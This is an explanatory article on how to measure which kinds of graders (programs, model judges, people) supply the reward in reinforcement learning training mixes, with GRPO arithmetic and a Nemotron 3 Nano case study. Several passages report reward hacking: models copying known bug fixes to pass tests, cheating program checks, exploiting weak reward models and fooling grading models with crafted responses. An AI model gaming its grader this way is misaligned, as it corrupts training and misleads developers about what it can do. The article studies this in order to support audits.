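# Measuring the grader-type composition of a reinforcement learning training mix

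## How graded training works and what a grader share is

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models first pretrain the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus, then usually apply supervised fine-tuning on worked demonstrations. Reinforcement learning comes after that and can take the model beyond what the demonstrations contain. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, skipped the demonstrations and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

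The source of the scores depends on the task. For a math problem, a short program can compare the final answer with the known one. No such program exists for a condolence letter, so developers usually have a second model judge the result. Many training runs contain both kinds of task, and the grader share is the fraction of the training that each kind of grading accounts for. For the same run, this fraction can change more than tenfold depending on what is counted.

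### One training step

Tasks come from environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the environment business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions open to the model (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the context that determines what those actions do. They treat the grader as part of the individual task, but note that the terms are not standardized and the boundary between task and environment is fuzzy. A slightly broader definition is more convenient for counting graders, in which an environment is a family of tasks together with its tools and its grader.

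*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides a training step into six stages. First, the training program draws a batch of prompts. Second, the model writes several complete attempts at each prompt. Each attempt is called an episode, rollout or trajectory, and the episodes for one prompt form a group. An episode may be a single short reply or a long piece of work with many tool calls that runs to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Third, a grader gives each episode a number, the reward. Fourth, the program compares each reward with the others in its group to get the episode's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group. Fifth, the program combines the advantages with the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens to compute a loss, the quantity that training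 reduces. Sixth, an optimizer changes the model's parameters slightly, and the changed model writes the next batch of episodes.

To train the model in the AIME example, DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, drawing 32 questions per step and sampling 16 episodes for each question. That makes 512 episodes per step and about 5.3 million graded episodes in total. Generating the episodes took up most of each step in Verma's runs, because it is the only stage that produces text one token at a time. A long episode therefore takes far longer to generate than a short one, although each gets exactly one reward.

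### From scores to an update

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds the whole family of algorithms on one expression, the policy gradient. For a single episode it is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in them. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", since a separate setting fixes the step size. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token. The token the model wrote at position $t$ is $a_t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt and the tokens before $a_t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $a_t$ more likely, and $A_t$ is the advantage at position $t$. The sum runs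 over all the tokens the model generated, and the training program averages the result over the batch.

The sign of the advantage $A_t$ determines whether training makes the token more or less likely, and a larger magnitude makes the change larger. The direction term does not depend on the grader, so once an episode is in the batch, its grader affects the model only through $A_t$. The number of episodes can therefore be a poor guide to how much a grader influenced the training.

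Why an advantage and not the raw reward? A reward of 0.7 could be a triumph on a brutal question or a fumble on an easy one, as Verma points out, so the program needs something to compare it with. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second network to predict the expected reward. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at DeepSeek and their collaborators replaced that network with the group. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, computes

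$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of episodes in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of episode $i$, and the mean and the standard deviation (std) cover the $G$ rewards of that group only. With a single reward at the end of the episode, every token in episode $i$ receives the same advantage, so $A_t = A_i$ at each position.

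In Verma's example, four attempts at a math question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts, including any useless detours, and lowers the probability of every token in the two wrong ones, including any sound steps. If all four attempts had been correct, each reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. Such a zero-variance group takes as much compute to generate as any other but provides no training signal.

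DeepSeek's published version of GRPO also includes a clip, which limits how far one batch can shift a token's probability (Verma gives about 20% as typical), and a penalty that discourages drift from an earlier copy of the model. The clip has no effect on the first update after generation, so the reward-driven part of the gradient is the basic expression above. On later updates from the same batch, a token whose probability has already moved past the limit in the desired direction contributes no gradient from its reward. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, and developers also differ in how they average over tokens. Both choices change how much a given grader counts.

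### Programs, models and people as graders

A verifier is a grader that applies a fixed program, which matches an answer, runs a test suite or checks the final state of a database. A model judge is a trained model that grades by scoring against a rubric, comparing two responses or outputting a learned score. People can grade too, but in the standard recipe that Lambert describes, they compare pairs of responses before the run. A reward model trained on their choices then scores the episodes during the run.

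Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,000 tasks that call for tools such as calendars, databases and email clients. Each task had its own rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked every item as passed or failed. The reward was the fraction of essential items passed. GRPO can use any number as a reward, so the rest of the calculation is the same as for a math answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this to train on fully and partially verifiable tasks in a single GRPO loop.

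### Why the share matters

The main reason to measure grader shares is that graders fail in different ways. All of them are open to grader exploitation, or reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without doing what the grader was meant to check. DeepSeek's engineers saw this mostly as a problem with learned reward models. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), they preferred rules wherever possible because rules are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, in *DeepSeek-R1*, they used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training.

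Models can still cheat program graders. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and their examples involve program graders. A model that has to fix a bug may search for a published solution, or look at later versions of the code repository that already contain the fix, and the tests will still pass. Models also learned to cheat program checks in *Countdown-Code* (2026). Programs can also reject good work. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that rules are hard to write for tasks with many right answers, such as proofs or formulas that have many equivalent forms.

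A model judge handles that variety better, but the results depend on which model is the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed and varied only the model that applied it, and the choice of judge made a meaningful difference to the trained model. So an auditor who knows that tests supplied most of the training signal would look first for tampered tests and copied fixes. If a judge supplied most of it, the auditor would start with answers that score highly with that judge but would not with another.

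The other reason is that people already make claims about the share, usually for whole training runs and without a number. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training on "automatically verifiable rewards" as the major new stage in building language models. Lambert, in the online edition of the same book, writes that reasoning models trained with a large amount of verifiable reward "still utilize large amounts of RLHF" (training on human preferences). Neither statement has a unit, so both would fit a run in which verifiers graded nearly all the tokens while a judge graded half of the useful groups.

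Published counts do not always reveal the grader share either. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* reports that the company trained its model Nemotron 3 Super with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, over about 1.2 million episodes. The guide uses "verifier" for code that may draw its scores from tests or simulators, but equally from reward models, language-model judges or human preference labels. The three figures therefore indicate the size of the run, but not how much of it a model graded.

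### What a grader share is

A grader share is the fraction of a training mix that belongs to one type of grader. Three choices have to come with it: a classification of the graders, a unit, and a stretch of training. For grader type $k$,

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in S,\; c(j)=k} u(j)}{\sum_{j \in S} u(j)}$$

Here $S$ is the set of episodes in the chosen stretch, $c(j)$ is the type of grader that scored episode $j$, and $u(j)$ is how much that episode counts. Setting $u(j)=1$ gives a share of episodes. Setting it to the number of tokens the model generated gives a share of tokens, and setting it to one divided by the group size gives a share of groups. (An episode that several graders score together needs an extra rule for dividing it up.)

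The classification matters because the usual labels do not match the grader types. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, divides its training into verifiable and non-verifiable rewards and counts science and mathematics questions as verifiable, even though a model checks those answers. Two people who sort the same data correctly will therefore get different shares if one sorts by whether the reward is verifiable and the other by whether a program or a model grades the answer.

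*DeepSeekMath* divides the gradient of a training method into three components: the source of the data, the reward function, and the algorithm that turns rewards into a "gradient coefficient", the weight that reinforces or penalizes each token. This division helps in choosing a unit for grader share. Counts of prompts, episodes or tokens describe only the first component, so they measure how often a grader was used. A unit based on the gradient coefficient comes closer to measuring how strongly the grader affected training, which is usually what someone worried about exploitation wants to know. However, it requires access to rewards and details of the loss that few outsiders have.

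The share of a grader type depends on which stretch of training is measured, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. Its second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because more steps on that signal might have led to reward hacking. The preference models' share is zero over the first 1,300 steps. Over the whole stage it is at most 24% (400 of 1,700 steps), and lower if the last 400 steps also included reasoning tasks. Over those 400 steps alone, the last to shape the finished model, it could be much higher.

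### The example mix

A made-up batch shows how much a grader's share can vary with the unit used to measure it. The batch has 100 groups of 16 episodes, or 1,600 episodes in all, graded by two kinds of verifier and one model judge.

| Tasks | Grader | Groups | Groups with varying rewards | Reward | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Answer checker | 50 | 20 | 0 or 1 | 8,000 |
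| Software | Test suite | 20 | 10 | 0 or 1 | 40,000 |
| Chat | Model judge | 30 | 30 | Graded scale, standard deviation 0.1 within a group | 1,000 |

In each math and software group with varying rewards, exactly 8 of the 16 episodes pass. In the other 30 math groups and 10 software groups, all 16 episodes get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. Every chat group has varying rewards, because a judge that scores on a fine scale rarely gives 16 responses the same score.

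The judge's share is 30% whether we count groups or episodes, but it can range from about 1% to 50% depending on the unit and the loss. The 50% figure counts only the groups that teach the model something, and the judge graded 30 of those 60. The figure of about 1% comes from weighting each token by how far its episode's reward is from the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Chat gets little weight under this measure because its episodes are short and the judge's scores are close together, while a software episode has 40,000 tokens, each weighted by a reward difference of half a point.

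## Assigning each reward to a grader type

Every task in the example mix has a single grader of an obvious type. In a real run the type is often unclear, so someone has to sort the rewards before counting them. The usual label, "verifiable", conflates whether a correct outcome exists in advance with whether a program or a model does the checking.

Whether a task has a single correct answer does not determine whether a program or a model grades it. A chemistry question may have one correct answer that can be phrased in many ways, so developers use a second model to check whether the response matches it. An instruction to write exactly three sentences has no single correct answer, but a short program can check whether a response complies.

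| Grading method | Correct outcome known in advance? | What does the checking | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Yes | Program | Verifier |
| Unit tests | Yes, as expected behavior | Program | Verifier |
| Final-state check | Yes | Program | Verifier |
| Equivalence to a reference answer | Yes | Model | Reference-based model grader |
| Rubric scoring | No, only criteria | Model | Model judge |
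| Pairwise comparison | No | Model | Model judge |
| Learned scalar score | No | Model | Model judge |
| Human rating | Usually not | Person | Person |

To place a real reward in this table, start from the number that reaches the training program and work backwards:

1. Find the function that returns the reward and read its code or configuration.
2. List every call it makes to a model, and what that model decides.
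3. Note how the function combines its parts (a sum, a product, a fallback, a gate).
4. Give each part a class, then apply one attribution rule to all episodes with parts from several classes.

A grader's name is an unreliable guide to its type. In NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's library of training environments, each environment computes its reward in a function called `verify()`. NVIDIA's *LLM as judge* shows developers how to call a language model from inside that function, and *Dissecting NeMo Gym* (Xiao, 2026) counts 13 of 34 graders that do so. NVIDIA's *Task Verification* gives the `text_to_sql` grader as an example of judging by a language model, though a reader might expect a program to check database queries.

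Outsiders often cannot assign every reward to a grader type. For agent tasks, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes rewarding the model for actions similar to an expert's, using a domain-specific similarity measure. Either a program or a grader model could compute that measure, so these rewards belong in an "undetermined" row.

### How each grader works and fails

NeMo Gym's multiple-choice grader uses exact matching. It extracts a letter from the response, compares it with the stored letter and returns 1 or 0. It fails if the stored letter is wrong or the extraction rule misses an unusual format. A random guess among four options earns full reward a quarter of the time.

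Unit tests check what code does, so many different solutions can pass. In Nemotron 3 Super's software stage, the model edits a copy of a code repository, and tests score the result 0 or 1. The tests can be broken before the model starts. For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA supplies a script that builds 7,610 of the software tasks, applies the known fix to each and keeps only those whose tests then give the expected results. Even when the tests work, a model could pass them by copying the known fix. The technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) says that, to prevent this, the developers deleted all later versions of the code from each repository and blocked commands that could download the fix from GitHub.

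A final-state check examines what an agent leaves behind, for example whether the right booking is now in a database. If the program checks only for that booking, it will miss a second one that the agent made by mistake. A similar kind of check examines the record of tool calls instead. NVIDIA used one to train Ultra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The program counts an attack as resisted unless the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen arguments. On its own, this check would also pass an agent that did nothing.

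A reference-based model grader decides whether a response matches the reference answer. It can favor whichever of the two comes first in its prompt, so NeMo Gym's version has an optional second pass with the order swapped. More seriously, the grader may credit an answer that the response never gave. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, by researchers at Huawei, includes an audit of a grading model that normally cannot see the target values. Giving it unrestricted access, including to the target values, raised its false-positive rate from 11.5% to 15.7% on responses with no final answer, and from 18.0% to 22.4% on responses designed to fool it. Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed (95.0% against 94.6%), so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness.

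Rubric scoring gives the judging model criteria instead of an answer. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call such rewards "semi-verifiable" and the judging model a "verifier", which is one more reason not to classify rewards by the terms a paper uses. They trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with different judges, then had three frontier models score the results. A judge that agreed better with the frontier models did not always train a better model. On one set of medical tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.46 with Grok 4.20 as its judge and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed better with the frontier models. Very weak judges did substantial harm, and one left a 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its score before training.

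For pairwise comparison, developers often use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it scores two responses. Each response's reward depends partly on the other response, so the same text can score well in one pair and badly in another. Ultra's developers also saw larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one. Reasoning before scoring helped, but substantial failures remained, so they built a new reward model from Ultra itself.

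A learned scalar score comes from a network that reads a response and outputs a single number, with no explanation. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model using an off-the-shelf network of this kind as the reward. The model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 50.4 to 58.7, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, fell from 57.1 to 56.1. Training instead with a reward that combined rubrics, an overall score and code checks raised the IFEval score to 69.2.

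People are too slow to grade millions of episodes, so a reward model trained on their preferences usually scores the episodes instead. Those episodes belong under "model judge", even though the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The "person" class is only for episodes that a person scored directly.

### Why stage labels mislead

NVIDIA calls the main reinforcement learning stage of Nemotron 3 Super "Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards" (RLVR), but NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* lists three judge models used in it. One judges equivalence and instruction following, another evaluates safety, and the third is a generative reward model that compares pairs of responses. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, the developers used the generative reward model throughout this stage and then ran a separate RLHF stage at the end. Classifying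 only the RLHF stage as judged would therefore miss all the judging in the main stage.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's labels have the same problem. NVIDIA's training guide, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, describes the first stage as GRPO with verifiable rewards, but its launch command names a generative reward model, a general-purpose judge and a safety judge. NVIDIA then trained specialized versions of the model, called teachers, to pass their skills on to the final one. The reasoning teacher's data come from an RLVR mix that uses an equivalence-checking model to grade the answers to every prompt. All of that teacher's reinforcement learning is therefore "verifiable" in the sense that correct answers exist in advance, but none of it uses a program as the grader.

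NVIDIA's guide calls the instruction-following teacher an "RLHF teacher", while the technical report describes its training as "domain-focused RLVR". Both labels are partly right, because programs or language-model judges grade the instruction-following tasks and the developers also mixed in RLHF data.

Configuration files are better evidence. In Ultra's guide, each stage declares only the judges it uses, and the launch fails if a user supplies an undeclared one. An outsider can therefore learn which judges took part, but not how many episodes each one graded.

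NVIDIA has since described the mixture more openly. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single stage that applies RLVR and RLHF together and sends each environment's samples to a verifier or a reward model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also distinguishes verifiable rewards from rubric-graded ones.

### Episodes with several graders

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Huawei) assigns a grader to each criterion rather than to each task. Every question about an image has its own rubric. If a criterion asks for a definite value, such as a time or an option letter, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. For any other criterion, the same model judges the response and awards 0, 0.5 or 1. The rubric writer must not present a judgment as a value to extract, for example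 by having the model report "true" if the response describes a man's hat correctly and having the program check for the word "true".

The verified share of this method depends on whether one counts examples or criteria. In the data for training the grading model, 85.3% of the 18,251 examples had at least one criterion with a program check, but only 61.1% of the 58,224 criteria had one. A model still reads the response before the program checks it, and that model can be fooled. In the audit, responses designed to fool the grader won undeserved credit on 21.4% of the program-checked criteria, against 13.7% of the judged ones. The program still helped, since removing it raised the overall rate from 18.0% to 21.2%. This method is closest to a reference-based model grader, because the target exists in advance but the result depends on a model's reading.

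Weng and colleagues add scores together instead. For a prompt that has code checks, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

Here $s_r$ is a model's score against a rubric, $s_c$ the fraction of code checks passed, $s_g$ a model's overall impression, and $\alpha$ the weight of that impression. All three scores run from 0 to 1. For a prompt without code checks, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1+\alpha$, so models determine the whole reward. At $\alpha=1$, the setting for ranking finished responses, models carry two thirds of the weight on a prompt with code checks. During reinforcement learning the researchers lowered $\alpha$ step by step, which moves the models' part toward one half without any change of grader. (A language model wrote the code checks before training. They still count as verifiers, because only fixed code runs at scoring time.)

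Three rules can turn such a reward into shares. Take one episode with

$$r = 0.7\,q + 0.3\,c$$

where $q$ is a model judge's rubric score and $c$ is 1 if the response passes a code check and 0 if it fails. The last column supposes that all 30 chat groups in the example mix use this reward.

| Rule | Model judge | Verifier | Mixed | Judge's share of groups in the example mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
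| Main grader takes all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Split by weight | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 21% |
| Separate "mixed" class | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0%, with 30% mixed |

Assigning the whole reward to the main grader is simple, but it omits the code check from the record, and raising the check's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 would reclassify the whole episode. A mixed class avoids false precision and is the only honest choice when a developer does not publish the weights, but it provides very little information about a run's composition if most of the run is hybrid. Splitting the reward by weight is the best default when the weights are known.

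A reward should be split between grader types by their weights, not by the points earned from each. For example, if a judge's rubric score has weight 0.7 and a code check has weight 0.3, an episode that scores 0.8 on the rubric and fails the check earns 0.56 points, all from the judge. Splitting by points earned would leave out the code check, even though failing it lowered the reward by 0.3.

Even the weights describe only the design of the reward. In GRPO, a grader matters only to the extent that its scores differ within a group:

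$$r_i - \bar r = 0.7\,(q_i - \bar q) + 0.3\,(c_i - \bar c)$$

The bars mark group means. If the rubric scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half the episodes pass the code check, the weighted standard deviations are 0.07 for the judge and 0.15 for the code check. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the code check then accounts for 82% of the variance in reward, although its weight is 30%. If every episode passes, it accounts for none. A training log should therefore record the rubric score $q$ and the check result $c$ in separate columns, so that an analyst can calculate either figure later.

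Some combinations of graders need different treatment. Xiao describes a NeMo Gym proof grader that gives 70% of the weight to the proof checker Lean and 30% to a symbolic comparison. Both are programs, so the reward doesn't need to be split between grader types. The library's math grader tries a program first and falls back on a language model. Each episode is assigned to the type of grader that settled its reward, so one group can contain episodes of both types. If the model wrongly accepts one answer, the group's mean rises and the advantages of all 16 episodes change.

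### Gates, length penalties and default rewards

A gate multiplies the reward by 0 or 1, so it has no weight to split. In Huawei's method, the reward drops to zero if the response fails any essential criterion, only partly satisfies two or more of them, repeats itself in a loop, mixes languages or runs too long. A practical convention is to ignore the gate when it is open (1) and assign the episode to the graders behind it. When the gate is closed (0), it alone determines the reward, so the episode is assigned to the grader that closed it. That grader is a program if the response was too long, but it may be the judge if the response failed an essential criterion.

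Ultra's software training also had rules that bypassed the reward. The developers excluded unfinished episodes from the loss, so any count of what trained the model should exclude them too. Another rule assigned a negative advantage directly to the tokens of malformed tool calls, regardless of the episode's test results.

Length penalties are programs too, but they should be counted separately, because adding them to the verifier share would make a run look better checked than it was. NVIDIA set the coefficient of Ultra's length penalty to 0.25 for about the first 128 steps and to 0.08 for about 50 more. If all 16 answers in a math group are correct, a length penalty becomes the only source of variance in their rewards, so the group trains the model only on length.

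Some rewards are defaults that no grader set. One NeMo Gym environment, which trains models not to refuse harmless requests, gives 1 for helping, 0 for refusing and 0.5 when the program cannot read the judge's verdict. If 15 episodes in a group earn 1 and the last gets 0.5 because its verdict was unreadable, GRPO assigns that last episode an advantage of about −3.9, however good the response was. The environment also gives 0.5 when the call to the judge fails, a practice that NVIDIA now advises against for new environments. Logs should mark default rewards, and analysts should leave them out of the judge's share.

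### A narrow and a broad share

Reference-based model graders are the hardest graders to classify as either program or model. They have far less discretion than a model that judges whether a condolence letter is kind, but a response can still persuade them to give a wrong verdict. Because their classification may decide the result, a report should give two figures for "model-judged". The narrow figure covers model judges only. The broad figure adds reference-based model graders, including cases where a model extracts a value for a program to check. Hybrid episodes with unpublished weights count as zero in the narrow figure and in full in the broad one.

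In the example mix, the narrow and broad figures are both 30% of groups, because a program checks all the math. If a model checked equivalence in 25 of the 50 math groups, the narrow figure would stay at 30% and the broad figure would rise to 55%. For the reinforcement learning of Ultra's reasoning teacher, the narrow figure is 0% and the broad figure is 100%.

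## Counting environments, tasks, episodes and tokens

Once every reward has a grader type, the counting can start. The usual units are environments, tasks, episodes and tokens. A task is one prompt plus whatever the grader needs to score it, such as a reference answer or a set of tests. Each unit fits the share formula given earlier, with a different weight $u(j)$ for episode $j$:

| Unit | Weight of one episode | Question it answers |
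|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1 ÷ episodes run in its environment | How broad is the design? |
| Task | 1 ÷ episodes run on its task | How many different problems does each grader cover? |
| Episode | 1 | How often did the model face each grader? |
| Token | Number of tokens the model generated | Where did the compute for generating text go? |

These weights cover only episodes that took place, but developers more often publish the number of tasks in their datasets. A task that the training program never draws adds to that number but produces no episodes, so it doesn't affect the model.

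### Environments and tasks

The number of environments is the easiest count to inflate, because there is no standard for what counts as one environment. The NeMo Gym catalogue has more than 100 entries. One of them, `reasoning_gym`, covers over 100 kinds of task in algebra, logic, games and other subjects. Listing each kind separately would roughly double the number of entries without adding any tasks. The new entries would all count as verifier-graded, since NVIDIA lists exact match as the grading method for `reasoning_gym`.

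NVIDIA's definition of an environment has varied too. In its catalogue, *Browse Environments*, every environment is a "resources server", a program that supplies a dataset, grading code and optional tools. Another version of the catalogue also requires an agent harness (the code through which the model acts) and a state, and does not count reusable scoring components as separate environments.

Tool use also makes the number of environments ambiguous. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA trained on the same competition math problems with and without a Python tool, which an analyst could count as one environment or two. The name for the run's 21 components also varies. NVIDIA has described them as verifiers and as environments, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls them "environment configurations".

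Task counts are harder to inflate by relabeling, but they can include tasks that the run never uses. A script can generate a million arithmetic puzzles in an afternoon, and a run may use a few thousand of them. Some environments have no fixed number of tasks. On NVIDIA's package page, *NeMo Gym is a library for building reinforcement learning environments*, a dash in the table's dataset column can mean either that NVIDIA has not released the data or that a script generates it. When a script generates the tasks, the task count needs to be reported with the script's settings and the number of tasks drawn during the run.

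### Episodes

Episode counts measure exposure, including repeated passes over the same tasks. Ten passes over 3,000 tasks produce as many episodes as one pass over 30,000, if the groups are the same size. A developer can give a small dataset a large share of episodes by repeating it. That may be a sensible choice, but a reader who sees only the episode count could think the dataset has more distinct tasks than it does.

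Shares also depend on group size. If a developer samples 8 episodes for each chat prompt and 16 for each math prompt, chat's share of episodes will be lower than its share of groups. "Batch size" often causes confusion because it can refer to prompts or to episodes. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives a global batch size of 8,192 with 16 episodes per prompt. That makes 512 groups per step if the batch size counts episodes, as it does in NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron 3 Nano, but it would make 131,072 episodes per step if the batch size counted prompts.

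### Prompt, tool, generated and loss tokens

A token count also requires choosing which tokens to count, because an agent's transcript mixes text from several sources. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats the transcript as a single sequence that starts with the initial prompt and then alternates between model output and environment output. Prompt tokens come from the initial prompt, generated tokens from the model, and tool-output tokens from the environment. The loss normally includes only generated tokens, and may not include all of them.

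Tool output can contain as many tokens as everything the model writes. In a test of Qwen3-8B on WebShop, a simulated online store, *Agent-Omit* (2026) reports that 52.2% of the tokens were observations from the environment, 45.1% were the model's reasoning and 2.7% were its actions. Counting the whole transcript instead of only the model's tokens would more than double the size of such an episode.

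Adding up the input to every model call inflates the count much further, because each call includes all the earlier messages again. Suppose an agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and takes 50 steps, writing 500 tokens and reading 500 new ones at each. The transcript has 52,000 tokens, of which the agent wrote 25,000, but the inputs to the 50 calls add up to 1,325,000. An analyst who takes token counts from a usage log that adds up inputs this way would greatly overstate the share of long agent tasks, which often have program graders.

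The final transcript can also omit tokens that the model generated. Nemotron 3 Nano's chat template, for example, keeps the model's reasoning between tool calls but drops it when the user sends a new message, so reasoning from early in a conversation may be missing. It is safest to count tokens as the model generates them.

Training programs use a mask, a list of zeros and ones as long as the transcript, to select the tokens that enter the loss. Prompt and tool-output tokens get 0 because the model did not choose them. *AgentMath* (2025) applies the same rule to code interpreter output during supervised fine-tuning. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends building the mask piece by piece during the episode, then checking that it has the right length, contains only zeros and ones, and selects at least one token. A mask of all ones would pass these checks but train the model on every tool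 output. Comparing the sum of the mask with the number of generated tokens would catch that error.

Masking tool output is a convention that not everyone follows. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version of each model to predict only the agent's actions and another to predict the terminal's replies as well. Both versions then went through the same 135 steps of GRPO. At 4 billion parameters, predicting the replies raised single-attempt success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 5.6% to 7.2%. At 8 billion, it lowered single-attempt success from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised success within 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%.

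In those runs, the tool output entered the loss only before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also tested ECHO, which adds a prediction loss on observations, with a weight of 0.05, during reinforcement learning. No grader affects that part of the loss, because the target is the text the terminal returned. An analyst should list the observation tokens as ungraded instead of crediting them to the grader that scored the episode.

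A training recipe can also exclude generated tokens from the loss. The public recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, leaves out episodes that reach the maximum length of about 49,000 tokens without finishing. This rule may affect few episodes, but they are the longest. If 15 of the 16 episodes in a math group have 8,000 tokens each and the other is cut off at 49,000, the rule removes 6% of the episodes and 29% of the generated tokens. A separate guide, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano*, masks out any sequence whose token probabilities differ too much between the text-generation software and the training software, a mismatch that a bug in the generation software can cause.

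### Counting the tasks of Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA's published details about Nemotron 3 Nano, an open language model released in December 2025, show how far these counts can diverge. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes nine environments in the first reinforcement learning stage and gives rounded task counts for most of them.

| Environment | Tasks | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 121,000 | Answer correctness |
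| Competition coding | 22,000 | Unit tests |
| Science question answering | 135,000 | Multiple choice |
| Structured outputs | 9,000 | Schema check |
| Instruction following, explicit constraints | 46,000 | Constraint checks |
| Instruction following, several turns | 3,000 | Model judge |
| Long documents | 12,000 | Model judge |
| Workplace tools | 690 | Database state |
| Banking conversations | About 1,000 | Database state |

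The nine environments have about 350,000 tasks in total. The two that use a model judge are 22% of the environments but have only 15,000 tasks, or 4.3% of the total. The two that check a database are also 22% of the environments but have only 0.5% of the tasks.

Each grader type's share of environments depends on how the environments are grouped. An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Stage 2* lists seven environments because it combines the two kinds of instruction following and the two kinds of tool use. Programs check most instruction-following tasks, so the judge is the main grader for only 1 of the 7 environments, or 14%. The current version lists six environments, omits the long-document environment and includes only the open part of the data.

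The 4.3% figure also needs checking against the rest of the technical report. The list describes the science questions as multiple choice, which a program can grade by matching a letter. However, according to an earlier passage on data preparation, the developers converted multiple-choice science questions into open-ended ones and used both formats in the reinforcement learning pipeline. The passage links to the NeMo Gym environment `equivalence_llm_judge` for the open-ended format, in which a model decides whether a short answer matches the reference. So some question-answering tasks probably used a model to check equivalence, but the report gives no separate count for them. If there were another 135,000 of these besides the listed tasks, the broad share, which includes reference-based model graders, would be 31%.

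Math may also raise the broad share. The public recipe uses `math_with_judge`, a NeMo Gym grader that checks answers with a program and uses a model as a fallback. If the released model trained with the same setup, a model decided some of the math rewards. Counting all 121,000 math tasks as model-graded would bring the broad share of the listed tasks to 39%, which is an upper bound because the program grades many answers without the model.

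The instruction-following label is less clear. NVIDIA's catalogue gives "LLM judge" as the grading method for the whole `instruction_following` environment, while the technical report mentions a judge only for multi-turn tasks. The public recipe puts both kinds of task under one name, so the label may describe only part of the environment, and confirming this would require the code that ran. If a judge did grade the other 46,000 tasks, its share would be 17%.

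One of the two judged environments may belong in a different class. The developers generated question-and-answer pairs for the long documents and had a model evaluate the responses. If that model only compared each response with the stored answer, it was a reference-based model grader, and the narrow share would fall to 3,000 tasks, or 0.9%. "About 4%" is still a fair reading of the published list, but the uncertainty about classification is much larger than any rounding error in the counts.

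### Why the episode share is missing

None of these figures reveals how often a judge graded Nemotron 3 Nano during training. Each step used 128 prompts and 16 episodes per prompt. The developers kept a fixed ratio between domains in every batch, but the text of the report does not give the ratio. Different ratios lead to very different episode shares from the same list of tasks:

- If each domain's share matched its number of tasks, the judge would grade 4.3% of episodes.
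- If the seven domains had equal shares, and tasks within each domain were equally likely, it would grade 15%.
- If the nine environments had equal shares, it would grade 22%.

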